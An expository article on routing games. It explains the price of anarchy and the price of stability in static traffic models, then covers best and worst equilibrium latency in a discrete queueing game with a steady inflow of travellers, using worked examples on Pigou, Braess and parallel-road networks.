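# Best and worst equilibrium latency in routing games with a steady inflow of traffic

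## Static routing games, the price of anarchy and the price of stability

A routing game is a mathematical model of traffic, such as cars on roads or data packets on cables, in which each traveller chooses a route through a network to minimise her own travel time. Travellers slow each other down but ignore the delay they cause, so the pattern they settle into often wastes time that a central planner could save. Researchers measure this waste as the ratio of the total travel time under selfish choice to the lowest possible total travel time.

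Some routing games have several equilibria, so the ratio of equilibrium latency to optimal latency has a worst value, the price of anarchy, and a best value, the price of stability. The two can be far apart. Both ratios come from static games, in which departure times play no part. Scarsini, Schröder and Tomala (2016) computed them in *Dynamic Atomic Congestion Games with Seasonal Flows* for a game in which travellers depart at every time step and queue where a road is too narrow for them.

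### Choosing a route once

A static routing game consists of a network of one-way edges, a source, a destination (or several such pairs), and a delay function for each edge. If x travellers use edge e, each of them needs time ℓₑ(x) to cross it, and ℓₑ never falls as x grows. All travellers choose a route once. A traveller's latency is the sum of the delays along her route, and the total latency of a routing is the sum over all travellers, which is the same as

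C = Σₑ xₑ · ℓₑ(xₑ).

The social optimum is the routing with the smallest C. A Nash equilibrium is a routing in which no traveller can lower her latency by changing only her own route. J. G. Wardrop stated the condition for road traffic in 1952: all routes in use take equally long, and no unused route would be quicker.

Wardrop's version suits a nonatomic game, where traffic is modelled as a fluid and each traveller is an infinitely small part of it, so her switching routes changes no delay. In an atomic game the travellers are countable, and in the simplest case each adds one unit of load to every edge she uses. An atomic traveller considering a road with n other people on it must expect a delay of ℓ(n + 1), because she will be on it too.

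### The worst equilibrium and the best

The price of anarchy of a game is the total cost of its worst equilibrium divided by the cost of the social optimum. The price of stability is the cost of its best equilibrium divided by the same optimum. Both are at least 1. For a class of games, such as all networks with a certain type of delay, each term means the largest value for any game in the class.

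The worst-case ratio goes back to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*. Their network was as small as a network can be: parallel links between two points. Take two identical links and two users with one unit of traffic each. If both users toss a coin to choose a link, neither can do better by choosing differently, so the coin tosses are an equilibrium. Half the time the users collide. The busier link then carries 2 units, otherwise 1, which makes 3/2 on average, while a planner would simply assign one user to each link and get 1. No equilibrium on two identical links has a ratio above 3/2. (The cost here is the load on the busiest link, a different yardstick from total latency.)

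Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou deliberately used the worst equilibrium because they wanted to know what a system loses when nobody coordinates it. They called this comparison the "coordination ratio". Papadimitriou introduced the term "price of anarchy" in 2001, and the older term was no longer common in the literature when the journal version, *Worst-case Equilibria*, appeared in 2009.

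Scarsini and colleagues credit Schulz and Stier-Moses (2003), in *On the performance of user equilibria in traffic networks*, with the idea of the best-case ratio, and a 2008 article by Anshelevich and five co-authors with its name, the price of stability. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had already used the name in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* (2005). They also explain clearly why the ratio matters. A mediator who can propose a routing to the travellers may as well propose the one with the lowest total latency among those that nobody will want to leave. The price of stability measures the loss that remains even then, whereas the price of anarchy bounds the loss when we know only that the travellers have reached some equilibrium.

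### Pigou's two roads and Braess's extra road

The economist Arthur Pigou published the standard example in 1920. Two roads lead from the source to the destination, and one unit of nonatomic traffic must travel between them. The wide road always takes time 1, and the narrow road takes time x when a share x of the traffic uses it.

Nobody has a reason to take the wide road, since the narrow one never takes longer than 1. In equilibrium everyone is on the narrow road and the total latency is 1. If a planner puts a share x of the traffic on the narrow road, the total latency is x² + (1 − x), which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 1/(3/4) = 4/3. Under the planner's split, the traffic on the wide road is no worse off than in equilibrium, and the traffic on the narrow road takes half as long.

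The gap arises because a traveller who joins the narrow road considers its delay, x, but not the delay she adds for everyone already there. Her arrival adds 2x to the total delay. The planner fills the narrow road until 2x = 1, while selfish travellers keep joining it until x = 1.

Steeper delays raise the price of anarchy. If the narrow road takes time xᵖ, the equilibrium still costs 1, but the planner can leave just enough people on the wide road to make the narrow one very fast. The ratio is about 1.63 for p = 2 and about 3.5 for p = 10, and it grows without limit. So the price of anarchy has a finite bound only if the delays are restricted in some way. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives a different kind of bound, showing that for any continuous delays that never fall with traffic, the equilibrium costs no more than the optimal routing of twice as much traffic.

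Dietrich Braess described a stranger case in 1968. One unit of traffic travels from s to t, either through v or through w. The edges s→v and w→t take time x, where x is the traffic on the edge, and the edges v→t and s→w always take time 1. In equilibrium the traffic splits evenly and everyone takes time 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, which is also optimal.

Now a new road connects v to w and takes no time to travel. The edge s→v takes at most 1, so reaching w through v is never slower than taking the direct edge s→w. Likewise, going from v to t through w is never slower than taking the direct edge v→t. All traffic ends up on s→v→w→t, both variable edges carry the full unit, and everyone needs 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Returning to one of the old routes also takes 2, so nobody switches. The planner would ignore the new road and stay at 3/2, so the ratio is again 4/3. The new road has made every traveller worse off,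 which is known as Braess's paradox.

### Why 4/3 is the limit for nonatomic traffic

The agreement between the two examples reflects a general bound. A delay is affine if it has the form qx + r with q and r at least zero. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy of a nonatomic game with affine delays is at most 4/3 on any network. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses later gave a proof of a few lines in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (2004).

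Let f be an equilibrium and x any other routing of the same traffic. Freeze every delay at its equilibrium value. Since all travellers in f are on quickest routes at these delays, moving them to the routes of x cannot save anything:

C(f) ≤ Σₑ (qₑfₑ + rₑ) xₑ.

Since (xₑ − fₑ/2)² ≥ 0, we have fₑxₑ ≤ xₑ² + fₑ²/4. Substituting this into the sum gives C(f) ≤ C(x) + C(f)/4, so C(f) ≤ (4/3)C(x). The flow x was arbitrary, so this bound holds when x is the optimum.

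The bound compares the equilibrium with any other routing of the same traffic, including the equilibrium that would arise if some roads were closed. It therefore also limits Braess's paradox. With affine delays, opening new roads can never raise the travel time between one source and one destination by more than a third. Roughgarden and Tardos apply the same argument to a mechanical analogue of the paradox, in which a weight hanging from springs and strings can rise when someone cuts a taut string. Cutting any number of strings and springs leaves the weight at no less than three quarters of its original distance from the support.

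In these nonatomic games 4/3 is also the price of stability, because all equilibria of a game cost the same. The reason is a function that Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten wrote down in 1956:

Φ(f) = Σₑ ∫₀^fₑ ℓₑ(t) dt.

Moving a small amount of traffic from one route to another changes Φ in proportion to the difference between the two routes' latencies. The equilibria, where no traveller can gain by switching routes, are therefore exactly the routings that minimise Φ. Because Φ is convex, any mixture of two minimisers is also a minimiser, which is possible only if every edge has the same delay in both. So even if two equilibria distribute the traffic differently, every trip takes the same time in both.

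### Countable travellers

The argument fails when travellers cannot be split, because the average of two routings may not be a routing. Suppose ten travellers use Pigou's roads, where the narrow road takes n/10 when n people are on it and the wide road always takes 1. If all ten use the narrow road, each needs 1 and none would gain by switching. If nine use it, each of them needs 0.9, while the tenth needs 1 on the wide road and would still need 1 if she joined them. Both routings are therefore equilibria. Their total travel times are 10 and 9.1, and the optimum is 7.5, so the price of anarchy is 4/3 and the price of stability is about 1.21. With a thousand travellers and a narrow road that takes n/1000, the total times of the two equilibria differ by only about 0.1%.

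The difference does not always disappear. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, constructed a game with three places, U, V and W, and four travellers, one going from U to V, one from U to W, one from V to W and one from W to V. The edges from V and W back to U have no delay. The delay on each of the other four edges equals the number of travellers using it.

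If everyone takes the direct edge, each traveller has latency 1 and the total is 4. Nobody gains by switching, and no routing has a lower total. Now suppose everyone travels through the third place instead. The edges U→V and U→W then carry two travellers each, and V→W and W→V carry one each. The two travellers who start at U have latency 3 and the other two have latency 2, for a total of 10. If the traveller from U to V switched to the direct edge, she would be the third person on it and her latency would still be 3. The traveller from V to W would likewise still have latency 2 on her direct edge. By symmetry, the other two gain nothing by switching either, so this routing is also an equilibrium, with 2.5 times the total latency of the first.

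No atomic game with affine delays and travellers of equal size has a higher price of anarchy than this 5/2. Awerbuch and colleagues proved this in 2005, as did Christodoulou and Koutsoupias independently in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*. A short proof compares each traveller's equilibrium route with her route in the optimum. If she switched, she would find at most one more person on each edge than in equilibrium, namely herself, and the switch would not reduce her delay. Adding this up over all travellers shows that the total delay in equilibrium is at most Σₑ mₑ · ℓₑ(nₑ + 1), where nₑ is the number of users of edge e in equilibrium and mₑ the number in the optimum. For whole numbers, m(n + 1) is never more than n²/3 + 5m²/3. The total delay in equilibrium is therefore at most a third of itself plus 5/3 of the optimal total, so it is at most 5/2 of the optimal total. In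 the game with U, V and W, every edge with a delay has either n = 2 and m = 1 or n = m = 1, and the inequality is an equality for both pairs.

If all N travellers have the same possible routes, as they do when they share a source and destination, the bound drops to (5N − 2)/(2N + 1). This is 1.6 for two travellers and 2 for four, and it approaches 5/2 as N grows.

Bounding the latency of the best equilibrium takes a different argument, which finds a good equilibrium and then bounds its latency. The atomic counterpart of Φ adds up the delays ℓₑ(1) + ℓₑ(2) + … + ℓₑ(nₑ) over all edges. When one traveller switches routes, this sum changes by exactly as much as her own latency, so a routing that minimises the sum is an equilibrium. With affine delays, the sum lies between half the total latency and the total latency, so this equilibrium has at most twice the optimal total latency. Christodoulou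 and Koutsoupias combined this argument with the equilibrium condition to reduce the factor to 1.6.

They also built games whose price of stability approaches 1 + √3/3 (about 1.577) as the number of players grows. Each player in these games has one choice that is best for her whatever the others do, so a mediator has no better equilibrium to propose. The worst-case price of stability thus lies between 1.577 and 1.6, well below the price of anarchy of 5/2 but above 4/3, the worst-case price of anarchy for nonatomic traffic.

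### Roads with a limit

In the models so far, a road could take any amount of traffic, only more slowly. Static models in which an edge has a capacity, meaning a hard limit on its traffic, go back to the early 1960s. Schulz and Stier-Moses extended the question of how close equilibria come to the optimum to such networks, and Correa and colleagues worked out bounds. The traffic is again nonatomic, but equilibrium now means that no traveller has a faster route on which every edge still has room. Travellers between the same two points can therefore have different latencies, because a fast route may be full.

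Edge capacities are enough to destroy uniqueness. Take Braess's network with the free road from v to w, limit each of the two variable edges, s→v and w→t, to half a unit of traffic, and add a direct road from s to t that takes a long time M. One unit of traffic travels from s to t. In the good equilibrium, half goes through v and half through w on the old two-edge routes. Everyone takes 3/2, which is optimal. In the bad equilibrium, half of the traffic takes s→v→w→t, with a travel time of 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1, and fills both limited edges. Every route other than the direct road uses one of those edges, so the other half must take the direct road, and the total travel time is (M + 1)/2. This is twice the total in the good equilibrium when M = 5 and ten times when M = 29. The price of stability of this network is therefore 1, while its price of anarchy grows without bound as M increases.

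The example also holds under a stricter version of the definition, considered by Correa and colleagues. This version rules out equilibria in which a traveller blocks her own better route by occupying its bottleneck, a possible objection to the original definition.

The best equilibrium does much better. Minimising Φ over the routings that respect the capacities still gives an equilibrium. This equilibrium passes the test with frozen delays against every routing that respects the capacities, including the optimum, so the short proof above applies unchanged. With affine delays, some equilibrium therefore always costs at most 4/3 times the optimum, with or without capacities. Correa and colleagues proved that the bounds on the best equilibrium for other kinds of delay also stay the same when capacities are added. These bounds are 1.626 for quadratic delays and 1.896 for cubic ones.

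Another of their examples shows how much the loss depends on the way a model represents a full road. Two units of traffic can use two roads. One takes time 1 and has room for one unit, and the other takes time 2 and has room for everybody. With a hard limit, one unit uses each road, the total travel time is 3, and equilibrium and optimum coincide. If a delay that rises steeply as traffic approaches one unit replaces the hard limit, selfish travellers crowd onto the short road until it also takes 2, and the total is 4. A planner could get arbitrarily close to 3 by moving a few of them to the long road. The ratio is now 4/3 instead of 1, although the road is almost identical, because travellers competing for a full road delay each other.

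On real roads, congestion makes travellers wait, which a static game does not model. The usual defence of static models is that they describe the steady state of traffic flowing at a constant rate. Scarsini and colleagues reply that one must then also ask how the traffic reached that state. In a game that runs over time, unlike a static one, a traveller is affected by the queue left by those who set out earlier as well as by people choosing at the same time, and those who depart after her face that queue too.

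## The game with steady departures and its three latencies

In the model of Scarsini and colleagues, each road has a capacity, as in the static models with hard limits. Travellers may exceed this capacity, but those who find a road full wait at its end until they can leave.

### The rules of motion

The network has one source, one destination and one-way edges, and every node lies on some path from the source to the destination. Each edge e has a transit time τₑ, the number of steps a traveller needs to cross it when there is no queue, and a capacity γₑ, the largest number of travellers who can leave it in one step. Both are whole numbers.

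At each time step t = 1, 2, 3, …, a generation of d travellers departs from the source. The network starts empty and departures never stop, so the game has infinitely many players. Each traveller picks a complete route, knowing the routes of those who left before her.

A traveller who enters edge e reaches its far end after τₑ steps, no matter how many others are on it, and joins the queue there. At each step the first γₑ people in the queue leave the edge and immediately start on the next edge of their routes. The queue is first in, first out. If two travellers entered the edge at the same step, a fixed priority decides who is ahead. Earlier generations come before later ones, and the members of a generation have a fixed order among themselves. Priority only breaks ties, so someone from generation 5 who reaches an edge before someone from generation 4 is ahead in the queue there.

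For example, suppose three travellers depart together at step 1 along a single edge with transit time 2 and capacity 1. They reach the end of the edge at step 3. Traveller 1 leaves the edge at once, traveller 2 at step 4 and traveller 3 at step 5. Their latencies are 2, 3 and 4 steps, including waits of 0, 1 and 2 steps.

If one more traveller departs at every later step, the queue never shrinks, because the edge lets out one person per step and one arrives per step. The traveller who departs at step 2 reaches the end at step 4, finds two people ahead of her and leaves at step 6, so her latency is 4. Everyone after her also needs 4 steps, although 2 would be enough without the queue.

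The economist William Vickrey introduced this way of modelling queues in 1969. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *Bounding Residence Times for Atomic Dynamic Routings* that traffic simulators such as MATSim also use it. Its main simplification is that a queue takes up no space, so a long queue on one road never blocks the road before it. Some versions of the model place the queue at the start of an edge instead of the end, but this makes no substantive difference because a traveller spends the same time on the edge either way.

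Real drivers can change route on the way, but travellers in this game commit to a route at the source. In equilibrium this does not make a traveller worse off, because if the others keep to their routes, any switch she could make at a junction leads to a route she could have chosen at the start. *A Network Game of Dynamic Traffic* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studies a variant in which travellers choose again at every junction and ties depend on the road they come from. Every equilibrium outcome of the game with fixed routes is also an equilibrium outcome of this variant, but the variant has others that committing to a route rules out.

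### Averages over generations

A traveller's latency is the sum of the transit times on her route and the steps she spends in queues. Let σ be a list of the routes of all travellers, and let ℓₜ(σ) be the sum of the latencies of the d travellers in generation t. The average over the first T generations is

L_T(σ) = (ℓ₁(σ) + ℓ₂(σ) + … + ℓ_T(σ)) / T.

This average is taken over the total latency of each generation, so if d = 3 and everyone has a latency of 4, it is 12. Dividing by d gives the average latency per traveller. The factor d cancels in a ratio of two such averages, but it matters when comparing one with the transit time of a road.

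As T grows, the trips of the first few generations have less effect on the average. On the single edge above, the total latency is 9 for the first generation and 4 for every later one, so the average is 4 + 5/T, which tends to 4. The long waits of travellers 2 and 3 don't affect this limit, but the queue they leave behind does, because it adds 2 steps to every later trip.

Such an average need not converge. Suppose the total latency is 4 for one generation, 6 for the next two, 4 for the next four, 6 for the next eight, and so on. The average then keeps swinging between about 4.7 and 5.3. Its limit superior (lim sup) is the highest value it keeps coming arbitrarily close to, here 5⅓, and its limit inferior (lim inf) is the lowest, here 4⅔. If the average converges, both equal its limit.

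With these two notions Scarsini and colleagues define what a planner should do. A list of routes σ is optimal if

lim sup L_T(σ) ≤ lim inf L_T(σ′) for every other list σ′.

For an optimal plan σ, the lim sup of the average latency is therefore at most the lim inf of the average latency of any plan. Applying this to σ itself shows that its average latency converges. The limit is the optimal latency, Opt.

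The planner lives for ever and weighs all generations alike. She would reject a plan that saves today's travellers a few steps but delays everyone after them. A traveller makes only one trip and minimises her own latency, without considering the people behind her. The condition for a Nash equilibrium therefore applies to each trip separately and involves no average.

### Reaching every junction as early as possible

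Scarsini and colleagues consider only uniformly fastest route (UFR) equilibria, the Nash equilibria where no traveller could reach any point on her route earlier by taking another route. Nash equilibrium in general requires this only for the destination.

The two conditions differ because time runs in whole steps. A traveller who will have to wait a step at a bottleneck anyway can reach it a step later at no disadvantage, provided that nobody overtakes her. In the continuous model, where traffic is a fluid, the next particle follows immediately and would overtake her, so every equilibrium has the UFR property. In the discrete game, a full step separates the last member of one generation from the first member of the next, so some Nash equilibria lack the property and have a different long-run latency.

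The restriction also makes the equilibria easier to analyse. Cao and colleagues proved in 2022 that in a UFR equilibrium a traveller with lower priority never gets ahead of one with higher priority at any junction. They had no comparable result for Nash equilibria in general, and wrote that nobody had found an effective method for analysing them.

A UFR equilibrium always exists, and one can build it by choosing routes for one traveller at a time, in order of priority. The first traveller takes a shortest route through the empty network that reaches every junction on it as early as possible. Each later traveller does the same, taking the routes of everyone ahead of her as given. Only finitely many travellers are ahead of her, so the procedure eventually assigns her a route. A slightly modified version of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, computes each route.

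Nobody regrets her choice once everyone after her has chosen too. Suppose that a traveller with lower priority could reach some junction on Ann's route before Ann does. That traveller departed at the same step as Ann or later, so Ann could have copied her way to the junction and arrived at least as early, because Ann wins all ties. But Ann already reaches every junction as early as she can, so this cannot happen. At best the other traveller enters a road at the same step as Ann and queues behind her. Ann's latency thus depends only on people with higher priority. Her route was the best reply to them when she chose it, so it is still the best reply once everyone has chosen. *Atomic routing in a deterministic queuing model* (Werth, Holzhauser and Krumke, 2014) had used a similar argument for a finite number of travellers.

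The construction can have several outcomes, because a traveller may have several equally good routes. A network shaped like Braess's shows how this happens. Edges a, b and c lead from the source through v and w to the destination, and each takes 1 step. Two slow edges, p from the source to w and q from v to the destination, take 4 steps each. All five edges have capacity 1, and two travellers depart at each step.

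| Route | Transit time |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 |
| a, q | 5 |
| p, c | 5 |

The first traveller takes a, b, c and needs 3 steps. The second follows her, waits one step at the end of a, and needs 4, which is still faster than the 5 steps of the route through p. In the second generation, the first traveller also takes a, b, c and needs 4. Her companion needs 5 steps whether she queues on a and continues through b and c or takes p and c. She reaches w at the same time either way, and both choices satisfy the UFR condition. She has no reason to prefer either, but the next generation finds two people ahead of it on a if she queues and only one if she takes p.

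### The worst and best equilibrium latency

Since ties can lead to different equilibria, Scarsini and colleagues define two equilibrium costs:

WEq = supremum of lim sup L_T(σ) over all UFR equilibria σ,

BEq = infimum of lim sup L_T(σ) over all UFR equilibria σ.

The supremum is the smallest number that no equilibrium's cost exceeds, and the infimum is the largest number that none falls below. The definitions use them instead of a maximum and minimum because a game with infinitely many travellers can have infinitely many equilibria, and an infinite set of costs need not have a largest or smallest member. If an equilibrium attains the worst value, WEq is its cost, and likewise for BEq with the best value. The lim sup is necessary because queues can keep fluctuating in equilibrium, so the averages might not converge. Both definitions use the lim sup, so even the best equilibrium is measured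 by its highest long-run average.

The price of anarchy is WEq / Opt, and the price of stability is BEq / Opt. A planner could impose the routes of any equilibrium, so Opt ≤ BEq ≤ WEq.

WEq and BEq cover only UFR equilibria, so some other Nash equilibrium might be worse than WEq or better than BEq. Including all Nash equilibria could only raise the price of anarchy and lower the price of stability, or leave them unchanged.

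### The planner repeats one static flow

The planner chooses routes for infinitely many people and could vary them from step to step. Scarsini and colleagues proved that she can achieve Opt by solving a static problem once and repeating the solution at every step.

The static problem, known as minimum-cost flow, is to send d travellers from the source to the destination with the smallest total transit time Σₑ τₑfₑ, where the number fₑ on each edge e is at most γₑ. Efficient algorithms solve it. By the max-flow min-cut theorem of Ford and Fulkerson, a solution exists if d is at most γ, the capacity of the network's minimum cut. If the planner assigns the routes of an optimal solution f* to every generation, at most f*ₑ people arrive at the end of edge e at any step, so nobody waits and the total latency of each generation is Σₑ τₑf*ₑ. The theorem is that this sum equals Opt whenever d ≤ γ.

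In the network with edges a, b, c, p and q, the minimum-cost flow for one traveller per step uses the route a, b, c and costs 3. With two travellers per step, the only possible flow sends one through a and q and the other through p and c, and costs 10. It cannot use the route a, b, c, because a traveller there would fill both a and c, and each of the other two routes needs one of those edges.

The planner can get the total below 10 for one generation. If she sends both members of the first generation along a, b, c, they need 3 and 4 steps, 7 in total. But the one who waits is still at the end of a when the next generation arrives. If the planner then switches to sending one traveller along a, q and the other along p, c, the traveller on a waits one step and the generation needs 11 steps in total, as does every later one. This saves 3 steps once but adds 1 step to every later generation, so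 the long-run average is 11 instead of 10.

She could clear the queue on a by sending a whole generation through p, but p also has capacity 1, so the two travellers would form a queue there instead. Edges a and p together form a minimum cut with capacity 2, and two travellers have to cross it per step, so it has no spare capacity to clear a backlog.

The general proof starts with the case d = γ and makes this observation precise. Suppose that, for a sequence of ever longer periods T, the average number of people entering some edge of a minimum cut exceeds its capacity γₑ by at least α > 0 per step. After T steps the backlog is at least αT, and someone in it has to wait about w = αT/γₑ steps. The queue moves forward by γₑ people per step, so there are γₑ people for each shorter waiting time as well, and the total waiting time is at least

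γₑ · (1 + 2 + … + (w − 1)) = γₑ · w(w − 1)/2.

This grows with the square of T, so the average per generation grows without limit, even when the excess is small. With γₑ = 1 and one excess traveller every hundred steps, waiting adds an average of about 50 steps per generation over the first 10,000 steps, and about 5,000 over the first million.

Every traveller crosses every cut. At d = γ, if one edge of a minimum cut receives fewer people than its capacity in the long run, another edge of that cut must receive more than its capacity, and the average latency becomes infinite. A plan with finite average latency must therefore use every edge of every minimum cut exactly at capacity in the long run. If an edge receives too many people at one time, it must receive too few later, and another edge of the cut then receives too many. Scarsini and colleagues conclude from this that a long-lived planner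 does best never to create a queue, and repeating f* gives the lowest average latency without queues.

A direct argument also shows that queues on other edges would not help. In any plan with a finite long-run average, the average numbers of travellers per generation on each route add up to d, and by the same counting argument they cannot overload any edge in the long run. They therefore describe a static flow, possibly fractional. Its total transit time is at least that of f*, since a minimum-cost flow problem with whole-number capacities always has an optimal whole-number solution. Waiting can only add to this, so no plan has a lower long-run average than the repeated flow.

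If d is smaller than γ, the network has spare capacity and the planner could clear a queue. Scarsini and colleagues reduce this case to the first by placing a fictitious edge with transit time 0 and capacity d in front of the source. This edge is the only minimum cut of the enlarged network, so the inflow equals that network's capacity. The edge lets all d travellers through at each step without delay, so the two networks have the same optimum.

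Ford and Fulkerson obtained a similar result in the 1950s, when they reduced the question of how many goods one can ship through a network within a given time to a static minimum-cost flow. The planner's goal here is different because travellers never stop arriving. If only one group of two travelled, the best plan would be to send both along a, b, c, which takes 7 steps instead of 10. That plan is bad here only because another generation arrives one step later.

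### More travellers than the network can carry

If d > γ, at most γ travellers per step can cross the minimum cut, so the backlog grows by at least d − γ travellers per step. For example, let three travellers depart at every step on the single edge with transit time 2 and capacity 1. The first generation has latencies 2, 3 and 4, the second 4, 5 and 6, and the third 6, 7 and 8. The total latency per generation, averaged over the first T generations, is 3T + 6, which grows without limit. No planner can prevent such growth when d > γ, so Opt, BEq and WEq are all infinite and their ratios are undefined.

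The same limit applies to continuous traffic, where queues cannot stay bounded if a constant inflow exceeds the capacity of the minimum cut. *Long term behavior of dynamic equilibria in fluid queuing networks* (2021) conjectures that even then the equilibrium reaches, after a finite time, a phase that lasts forever.

Scarsini and colleagues therefore assume d ≤ γ. They define the two ratios for d = γ, the heaviest traffic for which the optimum is finite, though the formulas also make sense for smaller d.

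With d ≤ γ the optimum is finite, but the equilibria might not be, because selfish travellers might let queues grow for ever on a network that a planner could keep free of them. Scarsini and colleagues left open whether this can happen. Cao and colleagues (2022) made progress by bounding each traveller's latency. In a UFR equilibrium on a network without cycles in which every edge has capacity 1, a traveller's latency is at most the transit time of the longest route plus the number of other people in the network when she enters, including others in her own generation. Traveller 3 on the single edge reaches this bound, with 2 steps of transit and two people ahead of her.

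It is therefore enough to show that the number of people in the network stays bounded. Cao and colleagues proved this for series-parallel networks, which are built from single edges by repeatedly joining networks end to end or side by side. On these networks, WEq and the price of anarchy are both finite whenever d ≤ γ.

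## Parallel roads

A parallel network consists of several roads, each leading directly from the source to the destination. A traveller passes no junctions, so if she reaches the destination as early as possible, she also reaches every point on her route as early as possible. Every Nash equilibrium on parallel roads is therefore a UFR equilibrium, and WEq and BEq cover all of them. Scarsini and colleagues derived exact formulas for the optimal latency and the worst equilibrium latency of parallel networks.

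### Two roads, two travellers per step

In this example, a short road has transit time 1 and a long road has transit time 3, each with capacity 1. Two travellers depart at every step, as many as the two roads can carry. A planner sends one along each road, and nobody waits, so Opt = 1 + 3 = 4. The equilibrium figures below were calculated by hand from the rules of the game, not taken from a published example.

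In generation 1, the first traveller takes the short road and needs 1 step. The second would need 3 steps on the long road, so she prefers to wait one step on the short road and arrive after 2. Their total is 3 steps, one less than the planner's pair. But they leave a queue, so anyone who takes the short road in generation 2 must wait at least one step.

In generation 2, the first traveller takes the short road and needs 2 steps. The second would wait two steps on the short road and none on the long road, so she would need 3 steps on either and has no reason to prefer one.

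If she takes the long road, one traveller enters the short road and one leaves it, so its queue stays the same length and generation 3 faces the same choices as generation 2. If the second traveller of every generation takes the long road, each generation from the second onwards needs a total of 2 + 3 = 5 steps.

Suppose instead she takes the short road. Generation 3 finds a two-step wait there, so both roads take 3 steps. The second traveller takes whichever road the first does not, and each needs 3 steps. Again one traveller enters the short road and one leaves it, so the two-step wait never goes away.

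| Generation | Total latency if ties go to the long road | Total latency if ties go to the short road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Every later one | 5 | 6 |

There are no other long-run outcomes, because the wait on the short road never shrinks and can grow at most once, from one step to two. Every equilibrium therefore has a long-run latency of 5 or 6, so BEq = 5 and WEq = 6. The price of stability is 5/4 and the price of anarchy is 3/2.

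The two equilibria differ only in how travellers break ties. If a single traveller breaks a tie in favour of the short road, whether in generation 2 or generation 2,000, the total latency of every later generation rises by one step. Her own latency is 3 either way.

If the long road takes 2 steps instead of 3, the second traveller of generation 1 is indifferent between the roads. If she and all her successors take the long road, no queue ever forms and each generation has a total latency of 3 steps, which is optimal. If she takes the short road, the next generation finds a one-step wait there, both roads take 2 steps from then on, and the total latency per generation is 4. So BEq = Opt = 3 and WEq = 4, which gives a price of stability of 1 and a price of anarchy of 4/3. Scarsini and colleagues use the same two roads in an example with varying departures, and they also report an optimum of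 3 and a worst equilibrium of 4 for steady departures.

More generally, let the short road take 1 step and the long road g + 1 steps. The same calculation gives Opt = g + 2, BEq = 2g + 1 and WEq = 2g + 2. The worst equilibrium exceeds the best by one step per generation, and the best exceeds the optimum by g − 1. With g = 9, the three values are 11, 19 and 20. Almost all of the loss then comes from early travellers who strictly prefer queueing to taking the long road, so no way of breaking ties would prevent it.

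Scarsini and colleagues proved that on any parallel network the worst equilibrium arises when indifferent travellers choose a road with a queue. *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO* (Schmand, Schürenberg and Strehler, 2025) gives a related result for finitely many travellers and roads of capacity 1. If indifferent travellers always join the longest queue, every traveller arrives at least as late as in any other equilibrium, so this equilibrium is also the worst on average.

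### The worst equilibrium on any number of roads

For the general case, number the roads from shortest to longest, with transit times τ₁ ≤ τ₂ ≤ … and capacities γ₁, γ₂, …. Go through them in this order until their capacities add up to at least d, the number of travellers per step. The last road reached is the longest road needed, and τ* is its transit time. Scarsini and colleagues proved that if d is at most the capacity of the network,

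Opt = Σ γₑτₑ + (d − Σ γₑ) · τ*,

WEq = d · τ*,

where both sums run over the roads that come before the longest road needed. The planner fills the shorter roads and sends the remaining travellers along the last one, so each traveller needs only the transit time of her own road. In the worst equilibrium, every traveller eventually needs as long as the longest road needed, whichever road she takes.

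As in the two-road example, travellers begin on the shortest road and queue there until the wait makes it as slow as the next shortest. They then use both roads until the waits make them as slow as the third, and so on.

The speed of this process depends on how far the inflow exceeds the capacity of the roads in use. Let Γₖ be the combined capacity of the k shortest roads. While travellers use only these roads, d people join them at each step and Γₖ leave, so the queues grow by d − Γₖ people per step. Road k + 1 becomes equally attractive once the waits on all k roads have risen by τₖ₊₁ − τₖ steps, which takes Γₖ · (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) more people in the queues. Dividing this number by the growth per step gives the length of the phase, and adding up the phases gives the number of generations that depart before road j + 1 comes into use:

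T_j = Σₖ₌₁ʲ Γₖ · (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) / (d − Γₖ).

The formula assumes that indifferent travellers choose the shorter road, as in the worst equilibrium. For the roads with times 1 and 3, it gives T₁ = 1 · 2 / 1 = 2, and generation 3 is the first to use the long road under this rule. If T_j is not a whole number, either the generation departing at that time or the next one is the first to use the new road.

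The phases are easier to see with three roads of capacity 1, transit times 1, 3 and 5, and three departures per step. Since T₁ = 1 and T₂ = 1 + 4 = 5, the second road comes into use in generation 2 and the third in generation 6. The total latencies of the first five generations are 6, 10, 11, 13 and 14, and every later generation has a total of 15. Under the planner, each generation's total is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, so only the first generation does better without the planner.

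It remains to show that the latency stops rising at τ*. A road with capacity γₑ can be treated as having γₑ exits at every step, each of which lets out one traveller. A traveller's latency is the number of steps from departure to exit. If nobody who departed before step t has a latency above τ*, they all take exits before step t + τ*. At step t + τ*, the roads no longer than τ* have at least d exits, all still free, which is enough for the whole generation that departs at step t. So nobody in that generation needs a latency above τ* either.

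Schmand and colleagues obtained a similar bound without assuming a steady inflow. If all roads have capacity 1 and at most k travellers arrive at any step, no traveller's latency exceeds the transit time of the k-th shortest road.

### The same traffic at a different price

Scarsini and colleagues proved that, from some time on, the worst equilibrium sends the same number of travellers along each road as the planner does. On the roads with times 1 and 3, each road receives one traveller per step from generation 3 onwards in both cases, yet a generation's total travel time is 6 steps in the worst equilibrium and 4 under the planner.

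The difference comes from the queue on the short road. Under the planner the queue is empty, while in the worst equilibrium a traveller who takes the short road finds two people ahead of her. The best equilibrium, with a total of 5, also sends one traveller along each road from generation 2 onwards, but the traveller on the short road finds one person ahead of her. The same flow can therefore give any of the three totals, depending on the queue that the first generations left.

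In general, WEq − Opt equals the number of people each generation finds already waiting. For a shorter road e to have latency τ*, the wait there must be τ* − τₑ steps, which requires a queue of γₑ · (τ* − τₑ) people. Adding up these queues over the shorter roads gives the difference between the two formulas.

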